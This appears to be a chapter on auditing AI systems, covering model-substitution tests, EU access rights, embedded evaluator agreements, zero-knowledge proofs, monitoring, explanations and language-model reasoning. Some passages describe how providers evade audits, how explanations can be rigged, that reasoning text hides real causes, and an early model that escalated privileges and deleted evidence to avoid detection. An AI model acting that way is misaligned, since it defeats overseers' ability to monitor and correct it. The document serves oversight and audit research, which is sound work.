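Such tests have become cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they tend to choose, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five US cents for the models they priced. The test detected most substitutions among 16 models.

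A significant difference shows that the two sources behave differently on the tested prompts, but not why. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make their test reject a service that was using the right model. An added search tool or a hidden instruction could also cause the difference. If the auditor finds no difference, the service may still be using another model that behaves similarly on those prompts, and it may switch models the next day.

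A dishonest provider can also try to evade the test. If it sends a share π of requests to a substitute, the auditor sees the mixture

P(observed) = (1 − π) × P(advertised) + π × P(substitute),

which is harder to distinguish from the advertised model when π is small. Or the provider can recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the real model. In that case the auditor could ask any number of questions and learn nothing about what other users get. Auditors can make this harder by using ordinary accounts and prompts that resemble normal use.

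Cai and colleagues found that classifiers trained on models' text could not tell quantised models from the originals; their accuracy was close to 50 per cent. They consider word probabilities stronger evidence where a provider reveals them. They also suggest *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that can issue a signed statement about the software they run. Auditors with white-box access still need something like this, because a provider can show them one set of weights and run another. But trusted hardware works only if the provider adopts it and every relevant request goes through it.

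The statistical tests all compare a model with a trusted copy, and no such copy exists for a model that a university trained itself. An auditor of a dropout predictor can instead rerun a random sample of logged predictions through the audit interface and look for scores that differ by more than rounding. Even if every score matches, the university could have used the same substitute model to produce both the log and the audit results. To rule that out, the auditor can compare some of the scores with warnings that teachers received at the time and kept.

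## Rights of access and the protection of secrets

A university can build an audit interface and still refuse to let an outside researcher use it. To gain access, an auditor needs a legal right, an agreement with the auditee, or a licence that lets anyone examine the system. In each case, someone, often the auditee, also has to decide which secrets the auditor may not see or publish.

### What EU authorities can demand

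Article 74 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need these for their work. These authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale follow EU law. Where appropriate, their access includes remote access through an API or similar tools, subject to security safeguards.

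Source code is harder to get. The authority must give reasons for its request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests it can run with the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Requiring these steps first spares providers needless disclosure, but an authority may not realise what the documents leave out. If Moodle's code were closed, an authority that read its thorough manual would have little reason to look for the limit on training data.

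Article 74 doesn't mention a model's weights. Annex VII of the Act does, but it gives access to a trained model only to notified bodies, and only when all other reasonable checks have proved insufficient. An authority that wants the weights would probably have to rely on its general powers under the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 74 leaves those powers intact, and they extend to software embedded in a product.

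These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, an authority can hardly argue that it needs source code to check whether a system meets them. The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. According to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

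Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has requested from the provider is not enough to judge whether the provider is meeting its duties under the Act. The Office may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate risks on a European scale, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines in its request. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that refuses access has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

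Neither article helps an auditor without an official role. A researcher who suspects that a chatbot favours one political party can send the evidence to the AI Office, but can't demand to test the model's internals. Article 78 also requires authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so the public may learn that a system failed without seeing all the evidence.

### Platform audits and the decision against X

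The EU's Digital Services Act gives private auditors and researchers stronger rights, but only over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies that run them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. An auditor must not have sold the company certain other services in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These rules address part of the problem that Enron exposed, although the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

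The platform must publish the audit report. It may remove confidential information, but then has to send regulators the complete version and explain the removals.

Researchers can get access to the platform's data by two routes. Those studying certain risks to society can apply to a national regulator for access to data that the platform doesn't publish, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The second route gives qualifying researchers access to data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, without a regulator's prior approval.

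On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing the second route. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by *scraping* (copying pages automatically), and its application process put up unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered X's misleading blue check marks and defects in its advertising archive. X's published code would not have helped the researchers, because they needed the posts.

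The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so even this right to public data took two years to enforce. A researcher studying an election or a single version of a model may need the evidence within weeks. The Digital Services Act also doesn't help an auditor of a university's dropout predictor, because a university's learning platform falls below the 45-million-user threshold for access.

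### Anthropic's agreement with METR

An auditor with no legal right of access has to negotiate for it. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions.

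*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Anthropic gives six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. It excludes the architecture because METR also works with other companies and could leak it by accident, but it can approve an exception if a detail matters to a risk assessment. Other METR employees, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, have no part in the team's work.

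METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories. Anthropic also decides what falls into those categories (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR may tell readers what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and weaker rights to publish.

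Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic says it would prefer a pooled fund or government money, neither of which exists yet. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, so the parties to each contract have to settle these questions themselves.

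### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements that followed in November, which cover Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access appears "much more restrictive" than the pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

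Each assessor studies a different subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will set its own priorities as it examines OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models' internal computations, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems.

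Transluce will review some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, working on site for six weeks from early December. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides the devices, workspace and computing power.

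The terms differ most clearly in who controls the scope and the final report:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Broad internal access, apart from categories that Anthropic excludes | Four agreed questions about training, testing and internal use | Selected tests and models; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
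| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on what it can use from staff interviews | Transluce publishes, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let Apollo use what an employee says in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a safety test and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo has to find a record of the omission before it can publish the finding. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

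The limit on Transluce is more serious. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, but Transluce can't publish results about the internal-only model it will examine. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. That is better than nobody outside the assessment seeing it, but the committee is part of the auditee's own foundation, whereas under the Digital Services Act, unredacted reports go to a public regulator.

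Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers Altman's pledge unmet. Both judgements seem right. The four assessors will see evidence that outsiders usually can't, and a follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 may go further.

### When the evidence is redacted

METR's work at Anthropic shows that private evidence can add to an audit even when little of it may reach the public. In October 2026 METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. METR agreed, but attributed the low likelihood mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. METR also read the unpublished version of the report, which contained examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. According to 春夏冬, this evidence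 led METR to judge two routes to sabotage of safety research riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. METR wrote the review under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto, but Anthropic did not use it or redact anything.

A second assessment in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in the predefined categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

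METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions rest partly on hidden evidence. But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and nobody without access can check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

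METR may be able to settle a claim that its readers have to take on trust, so a system can be more auditable for the auditor than for the auditor's readers. Whether that trust is reasonable depends on METR's expertise, its independence and its freedom to say what is missing. A second team with the same access would help more than a longer redacted report, because the two teams could reach their conclusions separately and compare them.

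### Open code and closed data

An open-source licence lets auditors examine code without negotiating for access. Anyone can download Moodle, read how it calculates social breadth, run it on a test server and publish the results without MoodleHQ's approval, and critics can repeat the audit in the same way. If a developer also publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run any white-box test they have the resources for.

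The licence doesn't cover the student records, trained weights, logs and settings at a site that uses the software. MoodleHQ usually can't provide these, so a researcher who needs them still has to persuade a university to share them.

People affected by a system have a narrower right of access. Under the GDPR, a student can ask the university for the personal data it holds about them, which would normally include a stored dropout score. This can reveal an error in that student's case. To estimate an error rate, an auditor would need many students to request and share their records, and the volunteers might not be typical.

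### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Auditees have some good reasons to refuse access. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value for that reason, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. An AI company's training methods may well qualify. A competitor that learned them from a careless auditor could save years of work.

The holder of a secret shouldn't be the only judge of whether it outweighs someone else's rights. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. When the customer asked how the check had reached its result, the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets. The court held that a company in this position must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or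 a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling concerns people asking about decisions on themselves, but the same procedure would suit audits, with the auditee explaining what harm disclosure would cause and someone else deciding what the auditor may see.

Privacy is a stronger objection because access puts people other than the auditee at risk. A student who shared data with a university didn't agree to let an outside auditor read it. The conflict is greatest for fairness claims, since an auditor must know who belongs to each group to compare them. The July 2026 amendment eases this a little because, according to Orrick, it extends the legal basis under the GDPR for some processing meant to detect bias.

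The security objection applies mainly to model weights and safeguards. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, and anyone who knows exactly how a filter works can try to evade it. These risks justify care over where an auditor works and which details appear in the report, but they are a much weaker reason to hide how often the filter fails.

### Testing without taking anything away

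An auditor often needs to run a test on secret material without keeping a copy. The simplest way is to work in a *secure room* on the auditee's premises, using the auditee's equipment, with no ability to remove files. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce works roughly like this. In a secure room, the auditor can investigate unexpected results as they appear, but the auditee controls the computers and may be able to see what the auditor is looking for.

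With *remote execution*, the auditor sends a program to the auditee, which runs it where the data is stored and returns only the results. An auditor could use this to calculate a dropout model's recall at 20 universities without collecting any student records. To check that each university used the right data, the auditor can ask for a hash of the data set in advance and later compare it with a hash of the data that the program read.

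Even summary results can reveal personal information. Suppose a university reports that the model flagged 8 of 20 part-time students, and then 7 of 19 after leaving one student out. Anyone who knows who was left out can work out that the model flagged that student. The university can prevent this by refusing to report on small groups, or by adding random noise to the counts. Both make it harder to check how the model treats minorities. If the model found 6 of 10 dropouts in a small group and the noise can shift that count by up to three either way, the reported recall could range from 30 to 90 per cent.

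Trusted execution environments can provide evidence of which software they are running, and they can also keep the provider's and the auditor's secrets from each other. The provider loads its encrypted weights, the auditor loads encrypted test questions, and the environment releases only the agreed score. This prevents the provider from training its model on the questions and the auditor from copying the weights.

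Trusted execution environments work only if the machine's owner cannot break the hardware's protections. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from these environments on Intel and AMD processors using equipment that costs less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker can forge the signed record of what the processor ran. The attack requires physical access to the machine. That may be a small risk for a customer of a large cloud company, but in an audit the machine often belongs to the auditee, so the auditor should prefer a machine that a third party runs.

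### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It relies on mathematics instead of protected hardware.

Suppose a university wants to prove that its dropout model has a recall of at least 80 per cent on an auditor's test set, without revealing the weights. The university first publishes a *commitment* c, a hash of the weights w together with a random number r. The commitment hides the weights but prevents the university from changing them later. The auditor then chooses 300 past students who dropped out and sends the university their indicators. If the model is a logistic regression that flags students with a probability of at least t, the university proves this statement:

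"I know w and r such that c = H(w, r), and w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ ln(t / (1 − t)) for at least 240 of the 300 students."

The inequality is equivalent to p ≥ t, but it avoids calculating the exponential in the logistic function, which is awkward to prove. Software turns the whole statement into a large set of equations whose unknowns are the weights and the random number. The proof shows that the university has a solution. The auditor checks the proof using only c, the threshold and the students' indicators. If the cryptography is sound, a proof of a false statement has a negligible chance of passing the check.

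The auditor now knows that the committed model flagged at least 240 of these 300 dropouts. The proof doesn't show that

- the 300 students really dropped out, or that they are typical of all dropouts;
- the model is precise, since a model that flags everyone would pass;
- the university uses the committed model to warn its teachers.

Even if the students are a random sample, 240 out of 300 is compatible with a true recall of roughly 75 to 84 per cent. If the university saw the test set before making the commitment, it could choose weights that do well on those students and badly on others. To connect the proof to the model in use, the university could attach to each live prediction a proof that it came from the weights behind c. A teacher's copy of a warning could then be checked against the audited model.

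*Show Me You Comply… Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2025) introduces ZKMLOps, a framework that generates proofs like this as part of an organisation's normal machine-learning operations. Scaramuzza and colleagues tried it on a financial risk audit and compared several proof methods on models of increasing complexity.

The computation needed for a zero-knowledge proof depends heavily on the size of the model, because the prover has to account for every step of the calculation. A logistic regression that predicts dropout from a few inputs needs only a handful of multiplications per student. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The proof is smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it is easy to store. But at 15 minutes each, 300 test questions would take 75 hours on one machine, and 3,000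 would take a month. For now, this makes zero-knowledge proofs more practical for a dropout predictor than for an audit that searches a large chatbot for rare failures.

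## Monitoring tools and explanations

A zero-knowledge proof about a university's dropout model is out of date as soon as the university retrains the model. Any other test result can expire in the same way, and auditors use monitoring to find out when one has. Explanations of individual outputs help show why a system produced a particular result.

### Why an audit expires

Retraining is the most obvious reason, because it produces new weights. But a model can also get worse while its weights stay the same, which engineers call *drift*. In *data drift*, the inputs change, as when a university admits many more part-time students than before. In *concept drift*, the same inputs come to mean something different. Two weeks without a login might be a bad sign until teachers start handing out printed materials, and normal after that.

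A system can also change the data that later versions learn from. Suppose tutoring keeps most of the flagged students at university. The records then contain many inactive students who stayed, so the next model gives inactivity less weight and flags fewer inactive students. The students it no longer flags get no tutoring. Fernsel and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can introduce bias after release, and conclude that AI systems need continuous auditing.

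Finally, people may start using the system for a new purpose. If a scholarship committee uses dropout scores to decide whom to fund, an audit of the warnings to teachers doesn't cover that decision.

### What monitoring tools track

Monitoring tools can record a model's inputs, outputs and internal properties, as well as the environment in which people use it. With outcome data, they can also track errors for each group. Many systems also let users correct individual outputs.

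Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect because nobody has to wait for outcomes. One common measure, which lenders use for credit scores, is the *population stability index*:

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of people in category i during a reference period and bᵢ is the share now. Suppose the shares of students with low, medium and high activity change from 30, 40 and 30 per cent to 10, 40 and 50 per cent. The index is 0.32, and lenders conventionally treat anything above 0.25 as a large change. This tells an auditor that the students look different, but not whether the predictions have become worse.

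User corrections arrive sooner than outcomes but cover only some of the errors. A teacher can correct the model when it wrongly flags a student, but nobody corrects it about a student it failed to flag, because that student never appears on the teacher's list. Corrections can therefore help an auditor estimate precision, but they are almost no help with recall.

### When accuracy stays the same and one group loses

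A hypothetical university has 900 full-time and 100 part-time students. Before the second year, it makes a weekly online quiz compulsory in its evening courses but doesn't change the model. The quiz makes even part-time students who are about to leave look active.

| | Dropouts | Found | Missed | False alarms | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time, year 1 | 90 | 72 | 18 | 36 | 80% |
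| Part-time, year 1 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| Full-time, year 2 | 90 | 76 | 14 | 30 | 84% |
| Part-time, year 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 | 8 | 40% |

The model makes 70 errors among 1,000 students each year, so its accuracy stays at 93 per cent. In the second year it misses 12 more part-time dropouts but makes 12 fewer errors of other kinds. A tool that tracks only accuracy would show no change, even though recall for part-time students halves.

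Monitoring the model's outputs by group could give an early warning. The model flags 34 per cent of part-time students in the first year and 20 per cent in the second, and the university can see this drop before it knows who dropped out. The drop might mean that fewer part-time students were at risk, so the university still needs the dropout outcomes to interpret it.

To find the cause, an auditor can run the current model on the first year's records. If recall for part-time students is 80 per cent again, the students or their courses have changed. If it is 40 per cent, someone has probably changed the model or the software around it.

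Monthly checks of many groups will produce some false alarms, so the university should decide in advance what triggers an investigation. It should also record every alarm and what staff did about it, so that an auditor can tell whether staff investigated an alarm or ignored it.

### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's model Claude had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three faults in the infrastructure that ran the model, and described them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). One fault sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.

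The damage was more widespread than the first figure suggests. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some got several bad answers in a row, because follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server.

Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. User complaints were therefore essential to the monitoring. An auditor should monitor the whole system, because in this case checking the model's weights would have found nothing wrong.

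### Dashboards that are useless to an auditor

An accurate dashboard can still give an auditor nothing to test. If it displays "model health: 93%", the auditor has to find out which measure this is, which model version and students it covers, and how many outcomes are still unknown. Moodle's evaluation mode, for example, reports a score for a temporary model instead of the one used to warn teachers.

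The choice of comparison can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a tool compares each month's recall with the previous month's and raises an alarm if it drops by five percentage points. A model that loses one point a month will never trigger the alarm, although its recall will fall from 80 to 56 per cent in two years. Comparing each month with a fixed reference period would trigger it within half a year.

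An auditor who has the records behind the dashboard can solve most of these problems by recalculating the score, breaking it down by group and choosing another reference period. Later auditors cannot do this if the provider keeps only the monthly scores. Because the records come from the auditee, the auditor also has to consider whether they are complete.

### Continuous auditing and AuditMAI

*Continuous auditing* comes from finance and means checking a system automatically at regular intervals. Waltersdorfer and colleagues designed AuditMAI as a blueprint for applying it to AI. They derived four requirements from two industrial projects: auditors need help identifying the relevant evidence, flexible ways to collect it from components that use different formats, automatic collection and storage, and an easy way to analyse the results.

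One of the projects concerned the federal agency that extracts facts from environmental permits. Users can correct the system's suggestions, and its operators wanted to know which types of fact users corrected most often. The other involved small health companies that store their users' data on a shared platform. The operators wanted to know whether the software had checked for consent when it collected the data, and outside analysts wanted to know which software libraries a study had used.

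AuditMAI divides an audit into four steps, which a university could apply to its dropout predictor:

1. *Scoping*: choose the questions, such as whether recall for part-time students has fallen.
2. *Setup*: decide which records can answer them, and connect predictions in one database with enrolments in another.
3. *Collection*: gather the records automatically while the system runs.
4. *Analysis and reporting*: run the queries, report the results and start again.

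Setup is easy to underestimate. Many universities keep predictions and enrolment records in separate systems, and a tool can't calculate recall unless it can match the two.

Waltersdorfer and colleagues have built only part of the blueprint, as a prototype called AuditBox, and have not yet evaluated the whole. They also acknowledge that two projects may not be typical. Automation adds a further risk, because a program that repeats the same query every month will answer that question reliably but miss any problem that nobody thought of in the first step. The auditor therefore has to revisit the questions when the system, its users or its purpose changes.

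### Monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Providers must actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data to evaluate whether each system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover how the system interacts with other AI systems. It must also be proportionate to the technology and its risks, according to the marked-up text from Osborne Clarke.

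The provider may get the data from deployers or other sources. The provider of a dropout predictor needs the university's cooperation, because only the university knows who dropped out. Article 72 doesn't specify which measures or groups to track. Unless its monitoring plan or an authority requires more, a provider could monitor only overall accuracy and miss the problem in the example above. The monitoring duty also excludes sensitive operational data from law enforcement agencies, whose systems are among the hardest for outsiders to audit.

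Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the duty will have little practical effect until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply.

Article 73 helps auditors after something has gone wrong. A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. It must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that a quick repair could destroy. The AI Office can also order a company whose systems it supervises to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance.

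### Weights, attributions and counterfactuals

Monitoring can show an auditor that a model now misses part-time students, but usually not why. Three common kinds of explanation might help. Suppose a simple dropout model uses two inputs and calculates

z = −1 + 0.5 × (weeks without a login) − 0.4 × (forum posts),

then turns z into a probability with the logistic function. It flags a student if the probability is at least 50 per cent, which means that z is at least 0. A student with four weeks of inactivity and one post has z = 0.6 and a dropout risk of 65 per cent, so the model flags them.

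*Feature weights* are the numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Here each inactive week adds 0.5 to z, which multiplies the odds of dropping out by e^0.5, or about 1.65. Each post multiplies the odds by about 0.67. These multipliers are the same for every student.

A *feature attribution* explains one output by dividing its difference from a baseline among the inputs. If the average student has one inactive week and three posts, the average z is −1.7, which is 2.3 lower than this student's. Inactivity accounts for 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 of the difference, and having fewer posts accounts for −0.4 × (1 − 3) = 0.8. Moodle gives teachers a similar but simpler explanation by highlighting influential indicators.

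A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, if the student had made three posts instead of one, the model would have estimated their risk at 45 per cent and would not have flagged them.

### Does the explanation describe the model?

A list of this small model's weights describes it exactly, provided that they are the weights in use. People often mistake the weights for a description of students. A negative weight on forum posts doesn't establish that posting keeps anyone at university, because motivated students may both post more and be more likely to stay.

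The attribution is also exact, but its meaning depends on the baseline. If we compare the same student with the average dropout, with, say, five inactive weeks and one post, inactivity contributes −0.5 and posts contribute nothing. Four weeks without a login was the main reason for the high risk under the first baseline, but it lowers the risk under the second. Both attributions are correct, but teachers could easily misread a display that shows only "inactivity: −0.5". An auditor needs to know the baseline before using an attribution as evidence.

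A counterfactual is the easiest explanation to check, because the auditor can change the number of posts from one to three and run the model again. But there are usually several counterfactuals, and a provider can choose which to display. This student, for example, would also have avoided the flag with two inactive weeks instead of four. A counterfactual also shows only what would change the model's output. Writing "hello" twice in the forum would remove the flag without making the student any more likely to graduate.

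For larger models, auditors depend on software that estimates attributions, such as SHAP, which is based on a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. These estimates can look as clear as the attribution above but be much less informative.

### Bilodeau's impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on what people can infer from attributions. The theorem has three main conditions:

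- the method is *complete*, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline;
- it is *linear*, so if one model is a weighted sum of others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs;
- the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, whose members can behave very differently near one input and still give similar outputs elsewhere.

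SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, meet the first two conditions, and neural networks easily meet the third. A rule might use only the attributions to decide between two possibilities, such as whether an extra forum post would raise or lower a student's risk. In the worst case, no such rule is better than random guessing. If a rule is right 90 per cent of the time when the risk would rise, there are models for which it is right at most 10 per cent of the time when the risk would fall.

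For example, suppose a model's only input is a student's number of posts. It predicts a risk of 60 per cent for a student with three posts, and its average prediction is 40 per cent. Completeness requires the attribution for posts to be 20 percentage points. In one such model, a fourth post lowers the risk to 50 per cent. In another, it raises the risk to 70 per cent, and lower predictions for other students keep the average at 40. The attribution is 20 points in both cases, so nobody can use it to tell the two models apart.

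The theorem means that an auditor needs other evidence before relying on an attribution for a neural network, though it doesn't imply that every such attribution will mislead. It doesn't apply to the small logistic model, where the effect of a post on z is the same for everyone. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. An auditor who wants to know the effect of a fourth post can add one and rerun the model. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's welfare model took this approach when they changed every person's gender and compared the scores.

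### Explanations built to mislead

The theorem concerns honest models, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that a dishonest provider can exploit the way some attribution methods work. LIME and SHAP both change a person's data many times and observe how the output changes. Many of the altered records describe implausible people, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise such records. Their system used a model that decided by race for real people and a harmless model for the artificial records. The explanations then pointed to harmless features.

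Later research produced both attacks and defences. In 2021, Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactual explanations seemed fair, but when the input was altered slightly, the explanations offered some groups much easier ways to change a decision. Laberge and colleagues (2023) showed that a company could make a sensitive feature look much less important without changing the model, by choosing which people's records to give an auditor as the baseline for comparison. The selection could still pass a statistical check. Defences include generating more realistic records and looking for signs that a model treats artificial records differently.

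To guard against these attacks, auditors should run the explanation method themselves and choose the baseline, from a complete list of records if possible. They should also compare the method's results with tests on real people. A system that uses race to decide about real people will still show unequal results for otherwise similar people of different races, whatever its explanations show.

### The stated reasoning of language models

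A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary words, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is convenient for auditors, but the model produces it by the same process as any other text, and it is not guaranteed to contain the real reasons for the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, an auditor reading the reasoning would have found a sensible argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that caused it.

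Written reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If an agent writes that it will delete a log to avoid detection, the auditor has a good reason to investigate, but an agent may also delete a log for that reason without writing it down.

This evidence may also be getting weaker. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could degrade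 as AI develops.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers have responded by trying to read a model's activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one method. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation h into a short English text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

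FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The method reached about 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

Anthropic has used NLAs in pre-release audits of its models. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the NLA's text described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 treated an English-speaking user as Russian. The NLA texts led the auditors to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The auditors could then check the data itself, so their conclusion no longer depended on the NLA.

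Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that training rewards texts that let the second copy identify the activation, even if they don't correctly describe what the activation does. Similarly, the description "the man in the red hat" may be enough to find someone in a crowd even if the hat is orange, and it doesn't explain why he came. The training also starts with another model's summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty keeps the output close to their style. This helps make the texts readable but doesn't ensure that they are true.

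Šekrst and Geld prefer explanations that researchers have tested by intervention. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed an internal feature for Texas and activated one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This result counts as evidence because the check could have failed.

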